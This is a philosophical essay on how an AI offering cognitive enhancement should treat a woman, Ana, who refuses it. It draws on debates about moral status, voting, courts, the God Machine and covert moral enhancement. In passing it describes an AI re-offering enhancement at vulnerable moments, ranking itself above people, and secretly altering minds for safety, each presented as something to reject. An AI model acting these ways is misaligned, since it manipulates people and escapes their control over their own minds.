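After Ana says no, the AI should stop raising the subject but leave the offer open in case she brings it up. It could ask her once what she would like to hear about in future. She might want to know if a new version spares her love of singing, or want a reminder before she reaches any age limit. She might never want to hear about the course again, and she shouldn't have to explain why.

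If someone who has declined an enhancement wants occasional reminders, she should choose the dates herself. Otherwise the AI could repeat the offer when she is vulnerable, such as the week after a funeral or the morning after a colleague's promotion, and rationalize the timing as a response to her changed circumstances. It also shouldn't volunteer how many of her colleagues have accepted, or add a gift that wasn't part of the previous offer.

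The AI may break its silence to correct its own mistake. If it told her that the course had a 5% chance of causing lasting headaches and the true figure is 0.5%, she refused based on false information, and it owes her the right number unless she has asked to hear nothing more. It would owe her the same correction if she had accepted and the risk turned out to be higher. A slight improvement to the course doesn't count as a correction, because otherwise the AI could restart the conversation with every update.

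The AI should also be as ready to ask people to reconsider an acceptance as a refusal. If it asks only those who refuse, acceptances will gradually accumulate, even if people change their minds equally often in both directions. If it invites Ana to reconsider six months after she refuses, it should wait a similar time before starting the course for someone who accepts, and invite that person to reconsider too.

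These limits have to apply to everyone who asks on the same provider's behalf. If Ana turns down the course when her own assistant offers it in March, neither the AI at her office nor the one at her doctor's clinic should raise it in April or May. When a newer model replaces her assistant, her refusal should carry over with the rest of her settings.

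## The standing of people who stay as they are

Suppose the AI respects Ana's final refusal. Twenty years later, most of her neighbours have taken the course several times and find talking to her rather slow. Although nobody has altered her mind or pressed her to reconsider, she could lose a great deal if her neighbours came to think that her interests or her vote should count for less than theirs. Wikler worried that enhanced people might run the life of someone like Ana for her own good. They might also decide that they could sacrifice her for their own benefit.

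### Whether anyone could count for more

A being's *moral status* is how much it matters for its own sake. Most people think a sheep has some moral status and a person has more. If people rank above sheep because of how they think, beings who thought far better than people might rank above people.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts this. According to Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Buchanan treats being a person as a threshold. Someone crosses it if she can act on reasons, hold others to account and be held to account herself, and how well she does these things makes no difference to her status. This fits most people's belief that a brilliant judge has no stronger right to life than a man who struggles to read a bus timetable. On this view, the AI could enhance all of Ana's neighbours without raising their status above hers.

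Agar replies that two kinds of threshold, which he takes from the philosopher Thomas Douglas, could explain the equality we see. Beyond a *strong* threshold, no improvement makes any difference. Beyond a *weak* one, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. A weak threshold works like entry to a language school's intermediate class, which takes students with quite different levels of Spanish, though a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. Everyone alive today may be in the intermediate class, so our equality doesn't rule out an advanced one.

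Buchanan also points out that nobody seems able to say what a higher moral status would require. Agar thinks we should expect this. If the requirement is a way of reasoning, anyone who properly understood it could already reason that way, so people who fall short can't describe it. He therefore argues by induction: rocks have no moral status, sheep have some, and persons have more. Since reasoning can improve without limit, he thinks there are probably further levels above ours.

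Rocks, sheep and people give us only three levels to generalize from, and the level for rocks adds little. Each step up also added a new capacity, first the ability to suffer and then the ability to answer for one's actions. A much cleverer neighbour might simply have more of the capacities Ana already has.

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, suspects Buchanan is right that having more of the capacities we already have wouldn't raise anyone's moral status. But he thinks several enhancements together could produce a new capacity, as improvements in animal minds eventually produced ours. For example, enhanced people might directly experience someone else's feelings while also reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us. He finds it suspiciously convenient for us to believe that the only important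 threshold is the one between animals and us.

Even if moral status depends on mental capacities, more capacity might not mean more status. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* connects status with vulnerability, so people who had become very hard to hurt would have lower status than Ana.

### What a higher status would permit

Most people think it could be right to kill one innocent person if nothing else would save enough others. Suppose the number is about a thousand. McMahan then imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals. If their status were higher than ours, it might be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save only 900 supra-persons. Killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

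Such emergencies are rare, so this might make little practical difference to Ana. Agar worries more about what he calls supreme opportunities, in which sacrificing someone would bring a large benefit rather than prevent a disaster. We don't let researchers kill a patient to find a cure, however many people it would help. This may be because the patient can reason about what she does, or because nobody else has a higher status than she does. If the second explanation is right, she would lose her protection when beings with a higher status appeared. Agar favours that explanation because we already sacrifice things of lower status for those of higher status, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys to help people.

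His examples fit the other explanation equally well, because carrots and monkeys also can't reason in the relevant way. We have never seen a case where a being could ask why it should die for someone else's cure, and its death was still acceptable because cleverer beings would benefit. Ana could ask that question and would be entitled to an answer, however clever her neighbours had become.

Agar concludes that we should avoid creating beings of higher status, because their needs would take precedence over ours once they existed, and we have no duty to create them. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, agrees that such beings are possible but rejects the conclusion. Agar assumes that they would treat us exactly as morality requires, but he predicts our fate from how people treat monkeys, which is often much worse than morality requires. If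 people always treated monkeys properly, and compensated them for any harm, monkeys might be no worse off for our existence.

Douglas adds that creating higher beings could be right even if ordinary people lost overall. He imagines someone deciding whether to add humans to a world containing only other animals. The animals would suffer for it, but many of the humans would have rich lives, and it isn't clear that adding them would be wrong. Enhancement would likewise benefit the people who rose in status.

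He is right about the monkeys. His point about outweighing is less reassuring for Ana, because her neighbours' wonderful lives don't compensate her. If an AI made her liable to be sacrificed and justified this by the total benefit, she could fairly complain that it had treated her rights as just another quantity to add up.

### How the AI should handle the dispute

If Buchanan is right, the AI can offer enhancement of any strength without endangering the moral status of people who refuse it, though it must still consider the effect on their power. Agar would have the AI refuse to enhance anyone, even on request, past the point where a higher moral status becomes a real risk. The limit would protect other people, so it wouldn't be paternalistic. Nobody can say where that point lies, but Agar's weak threshold allows for all the variation among humans so far, so a cap near the ability of the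 cleverest people who have ever lived should be safe. That cap would easily allow the course that Ana refused. Douglas would have the AI weigh the benefits against the harms and look for ways to compensate those who stay as they are.

McMahan writes mainly about people who already live with a large gap in ability. They are conscious, but since birth have had no more mental capacity or potential than the most developed animals. Nearly everyone believes that killing them for their organs would be as wrong as killing anyone else. McMahan argues that nobody has reconciled this with the common belief that killing a chimpanzee to save a human life would be acceptable.

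The status of supra-persons could count for or against the equal status of people with severe cognitive disabilities. If supra-persons would be merely our equals, then even an enormous gap in ability needn't affect status, which supports the equal status of people with these disabilities. If supra-persons would rank above us, that suggests status does depend on ability, which weakens the case for their equal status. McMahan says his speculations prove nothing, but he thinks consistency should lead campaigners for the rights of the cognitively disabled to become vegetarians.

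An AI that ranked people by ability would harm people with cognitive disabilities long before it enhanced anyone enough to rank above Ana. People who refuse enhancement, as she does, also have a selfish reason to defend people with cognitive disabilities. If a gap in ability could justify lowering disabled people's status, Ana's enhanced neighbours could use the same argument against her.

Agar thinks we should defer to much cleverer beings about moral status if they are sincere, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1. But mathematicians gain nothing if he believes them. Enhanced researchers who announced that they were allowed to experiment on Ana would gain from being believed, and so would an AI that put itself at the top of the ranking. The AI can study the theory with an open mind, but it should act as though every person has equal status.

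### Votes and offices

People with equal moral status can still have unequal power. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* (Sparrow, 2014) argues that if biology made some people reliably more moral than others, the more moral people would have at least an initial claim to a greater say in politics. Sparrow leaves open how far this applies to people who are only cleverer, but some of his arguments easily extend to them.

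One of them concerns the view that democracy is good because majorities tend to be right. Suppose voters face a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, and each voter judges it independently. The chance that the majority is right depends heavily on whether each voter does better or worse than a coin toss:

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 101 voters | Majority of 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
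| 55% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 45% | 16% | 0.1% |

An enhanced expert who was right 90% of the time would be right more often than a majority of the 101 voters in the first row, but less often than a majority of the 1,001. If public questions became so hard that unenhanced voters were usually wrong, as in the second row, adding more of these voters would make the majority more likely to be wrong. Sparrow also notes that real voters don't judge independently, because they get their information from the same few sources.

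However, someone who understood nothing about a yes-or-no question would still be right about half the time by guessing. If refusers did much worse than that, something would be misleading them, and the AI could help correct it. Many political questions also concern what a society should aim for. Enhanced economists may know better than Ana what a new airport would do to house prices, but they don't know better than she does how much her quiet street should matter to her. If voting were limited to enhanced people, they would also have less reason to notice what she needs.

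Mill, who firmly defended liberty like Ana's, proposed in 1861 that better-educated people should have extra votes. Many British graduates had a second vote until Parliament abolished it in 1948. Few people would bring it back now, even though graduates know more about some political questions.

Sparrow adds that an enhancement might fail while everyone still believed it had worked, and that a dictator could claim to be enhanced and therefore fit to rule. Equal votes protect people against both dangers, because nobody has to prove how good their mind is before they can help vote out a government.

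Sparrow summarises Buchanan's account of another way refusers could lose power. Enhanced people could work together in ways that others couldn't follow, and they would have a legitimate interest in excluding anyone who would hold them back. Such exclusion seems fine for a physics seminar, just as an orchestra may turn away people who can't play. But a parliament makes rules that Ana has to obey, so she should be able to stand for it, and voters can decide whether she is up to the job.

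In *Cognitive Enhancement and the Threat of Inequality*, Veit (2026) quotes a similar worry that a cognitive elite could gain great power. He argues that this worry doesn't justify a ban, because there is no evidence that enhancement would increase inequality, and it might even reduce it. But even an enhancement that gave the least able people the largest gains would leave behind those who refused it. If enhancement shouldn't be banned, people who refuse it need some other protection.

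### Courts that a refuser can follow

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king who fails to make law in eight ways. One is to write a code so obscure that nobody can understand it. An enhanced parliament could make the same mistake without noticing, because its members would find the code clear. Ana could then obey the law only by luck, or by doing whatever an adviser told her.

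A person who declines enhancement would also need to be able to follow any legal case against her. Suppose enhanced lawyers prove her guilty of fraud with an argument of ten thousand steps. Even if the argument is sound, she can't answer it, so she has no real part in her own trial. The court should have to put the case in a form she can dispute with help from an adviser she chooses, even if this makes the trial much slower.

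Most people can't follow every part of the law today, and many couldn't explain how a central bank sets interest rates. So people who decline enhancement shouldn't have to understand every institution. But they should be able to find out what the law requires of them, learn the main reasons for a decision against them, and have someone they trust check the rest.

### The Amish and Wisconsin

Some people already turn down what most others consider progress, such as the Amish parents in Feinberg's example, *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three Amish fathers took theirs out at fourteen or fifteen, and a local court fined each of them five dollars.

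The US Supreme Court decided that the state had violated the religious freedom of the Amish. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the state had a strong interest in education, but thought that one or two more years of school would add little. The Amish trained their teenagers for life on a farm, supported themselves and obeyed the law. Burger reasoned that a way of life that interferes with nobody else's rights should not be condemned for being strange.

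That principle would help Ana, but the decision itself might not. The Court stressed that the parents' objection was religious and belonged to a community with three centuries of history. It said that a personal rejection of the majority's values, such as Henry David Thoreau's at Walden Pond, would not have been enough. Ana refused mainly because she loves her choir and likes who she is, which puts her closer to Thoreau than to the Amish. The AI has no good reason to adopt this limit, because Ana's authority over her own mind doesn't depend on belonging to a church.

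A limit based on how a refusal affects other people makes more sense. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the same court ruled that an Amish employer had to pay social security taxes for his workers, although he objected to the system on religious grounds. His refusal affected other people's pensions. Ana's refusal of enhancement likewise doesn't exempt her from taxes or traffic laws.

In the Amish case, one justice dissented in part, because only one of the children had testified about what she wanted. If parents refuse enhancement for themselves and their children, the AI should offer it to the children once they are old enough to decide, and the parents shouldn't be able to block the offer.

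Ana differs most from the Amish in what she wants. They mostly asked the state to leave them alone, while she wants to stay in her town, use its hospital and keep working in an office. If every form and machine there is designed for enhanced minds, an exemption won't help her much. Disability law offers a better model. Since 1990, the Americans with Disabilities Act has required employers to make reasonable changes for disabled workers unless the cost would be too great. Ana isn't disabled, but she could be in a similar position if people designed the world for minds unlike hers.

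Viktor might object that she chose this and could solve the problem by taking the course. But taking it would risk some of what she cares about, and we don't normally tell religious workers to change their beliefs to save their employers trouble. Her neighbours have also made the town harder for her to use, so it seems fair for them to bear some of the burden, though they needn't guarantee that she earns as much as they do.

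### When refusing could endanger other people

Refusal is hardest to defend when it puts other people at risk. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu argue that doing harm is easier than doing good. A man with a car, for example, can kill several people in a minute but may never get the chance to save as many. Humans can already wipe out life on Earth, and cognitive enhancement and new technology increase that danger. Persson and Savulescu doubt that moral education can improve people enough, so they want people to research and use *moral enhancement*, biological changes that would make people behave better.

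This argument mostly concerns people who accept enhancement. Some of Ana's neighbours may have gained the ability to design a virus, but she hasn't. An AI could reasonably attach conditions to a very powerful course of enhancement, just as airlines require training before someone flies a plane, but it has no such reason to do anything to Ana.

But the argument does threaten people who refuse *moral* enhancement. Sparrow points out that the people most likely to commit mass murder are among the least likely to volunteer for enhancement. A programme meant to stop them would have to be compulsory for everyone, and might involve something like putting drugs in the drinking water.

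Nobody knows how to make people reliably more moral. Drugs can change how people feel, but stronger feelings can lead people to act wrongly, as in Sparrow's example of a judge who acquits a guilty man because she feels so sorry for him. The bioethicist John Harris, also a sceptic, argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) that the only reliable methods are old ones such as education and upbringing, along with cognitive enhancements that improve thinking in general. If he is right, Ana's course might itself be a moral enhancement.

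Persson and Savulescu reply that knowing what is right isn't enough. Some people see what they ought to do but are too weak-willed to do it, and some psychopaths know their victims suffer but don't care. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they say they want to strengthen people's sympathy in response to good reasons for it, not bypass their reasoning. They seem right that a clever person can still be cruel. That gives the AI a reason to offer moral enhancement to people who want to be kinder, but forcing it on people requires a further argument.

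### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu's best-known thought experiment is the God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. If someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes their mind or makes them forget the idea, without their noticing. It lets people commit lesser wrongs such as petty theft, because Persson and Savulescu think that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents a greater evil. They don't call this moral enhancement, since it doesn't give anyone better motives.

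They also think that most people would remain as free as before. If you want to stay in a room and never try the door, you stay freely, even if someone has locked it. In the same way, someone who never decides to murder anyone acts on her own reasons, and the machine never affects her.

Harris calls the machine horrific. He thinks people need the "freedom to fall", because nobody can choose to be good if doing wrong is impossible. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), he questions whether anything that removes this choice could count as moral enhancement. He also says the machine would stop people learning from their moral mistakes.

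Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from smaller mistakes. They quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who describes parents abusing their small daughter and then asks why anyone should need to know good and evil when the knowledge requires so much suffering. This reply is powerful because the girl's safety matters far more than her parents' moral education, and nobody has a right to torture a child. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes an earlier version of their view, that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss of freedom.

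But law-abiding people would also have reason to fear the machine. Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that it would make people unfree even if it never intervened, because whoever controlled it would have power over them. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not being dominated by anyone. Ana might never think of killing anyone, but whoever wrote the list of forbidden acts would still have power over her.

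Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the list, but they would put some acts permanently on it and keep others permanently off it. If members were about to reclassify one of these acts, the machine would interfere with their decision. They justify this by pointing out that democracies make mistakes. But people who design machines also make mistakes, and this arrangement would prevent anyone from correcting a mistake in the permanent classifications.

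### Stopping an act without changing the person

If stopping a murder is justified, it doesn't follow that changing the murderer's mind is. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* distinguishes restricting what someone can do, which could leave all his immoral motives intact, from changing those motives. The God Machine falls between the two because it leaves a man's character alone but intervenes in his mind to replace a decision.

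A computer that could do this to everyone on Earth could surely also jam a gun, lock a laboratory or warn the victim. Each would save the victim while leaving the attacker's mind alone. He would still face the police and a trial. If nothing outside his head could stop him from killing a million people, briefly paralysing his hand would be better than rewriting his values. The AI should start with whatever interferes least.

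The risk of mistakes is another reason to block harmful acts rather than alter minds. Suppose 10 people in a population of a million will try to commit mass murder, and the AI has a test that catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 10 would-be murderers and 10,000 harmless people. If it altered all their minds, it would wrong about a thousand innocent people for each would-be murderer it stopped. If it waited until someone tried to buy a dangerous virus and then blocked the sale, a mistake would usually mean a delayed order and an apology.

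Even blocking purchases requires rules. The AI should enforce public laws that people can challenge in court, and it shouldn't read everyone's thoughts to do so. Ana's refusal to be enhanced isn't dangerous and gives nobody a reason to treat her as a suspect.

### Secret enhancement

Parker Crutchfield argues that if moral enhancement should be compulsory, it should also be secret. As *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy* explains, he treats a compulsory programme as a public health measure because it aims to protect the population from catastrophe, so he thinks public health ethics should govern it. He concludes that a secret programme meets those standards better than an open one, even on liberty and autonomy.

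A covert programme could interfere with people less than an open one. To enforce an open programme, officials would have to track down people who resisted and treat them by force. If officials secretly added the drug to the water, they wouldn't have to physically restrain anyone, and people could carry on with their plans as before.

Alexander Zambrano objects that secret enhancement does not meet the conditions under which public health measures may restrict liberty, and that it undermines autonomy more than open enhancement would. Crutchfield rejects both objections in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019). Zambrano seems right about autonomy. Someone who knows about a compulsory drug can argue or vote against it, sue, or tell a doctor that it is making her ill. If the programme is secret, she can't do any of these things, and she may wrongly believe that her new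 feelings came from her own reflection.

Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to find. If the drug made people more trusting and a fraudster exploited that trust, the victims' families wouldn't know what to investigate. After people learned that a government or an AI had secretly given people a drug even once, they would have reason to doubt every later assurance about their water, their vaccines and their own opinions.

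We can accept Crutchfield's claim that moral enhancement, if compulsory, would have to be secret, and still draw the opposite conclusion. If secret enhancement is unacceptable, then moral enhancement shouldn't be compulsory. This matters especially for an AI that could run such a programme more easily than any government. It should rule out altering people's minds in secret, even when it has worked out that doing so would make them safer.

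### Duties to refusers

Enhanced people must keep providing some of the things that refusers need. These duties should be in place before many people take the course, while refusers are still numerous enough to bargain for them. Agar predicts that higher beings would help unenhanced people only after meeting all their own needs. He may be wrong, but refusers like Ana shouldn't have to rely on his being wrong.

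Whether or not Ana accepts the course, she must have medical care, housing, a decent income and ordinary help from the AI on the same terms as anyone else. This list of basic goods can't be fixed forever. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a linen shirt wasn't strictly necessary for life, but that a labourer in his day would be ashamed to appear in public without one. If Ana's neighbours one day need a new device to book a doctor's appointment, she will need a version that works for her.

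Institutions should test whether people who refuse enhancement can still use them. Before a new law takes effect, a public body could give 200 randomly chosen unenhanced adults a short explanation of it and ask what the law requires of them. If most get it wrong, the drafters would have to rewrite the explanation or the law. The AI could write clear explanations of most things, but people who refuse enhancement should be free to choose a different adviser to check its explanations. Hospitals and tax offices should also keep a slower service with a person to talk to.

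An equal vote may not be enough to protect refusers if they become a small minority, because the majority could outvote them every time. New Zealand has reserved seats in parliament for Māori since 1867, and a society could do the same for refusers. But reserved seats would encourage refusers and enhanced people to think of themselves as separate peoples, so it might be better to establish a few basic rights that an ordinary majority can't repeal and that refusers can enforce in court. The right not to be enhanced should be one of them. Enhanced people should have the same protection, since they may be the minority at first and could face a hostile majority.

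People who refuse enhancement should also have a say in decisions about it, including how strong the AI may make it. If a new enhancement would let people trade so fast that nobody else could run a shop, shopkeepers who don't want it have a right to be heard before it goes on sale. They shouldn't be able to veto every change that makes their lives harder, just as coachmen couldn't veto the railway. But the people who gain should help pay for the shopkeepers to find new work or retire, as Douglas's point about compensation suggests.

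Finally, the offer should stay open to Ana in a form she can use. After twenty years, the AI may be offering her neighbours a ninth or tenth course that assumes all the earlier ones, so it should keep the gentle first stage available, along with the clinic and the long pauses, even if nobody has asked for them in years. If Ana changes her mind at 65, she shouldn't have to catch up in a month, be penalised for having waited or explain why she said no.
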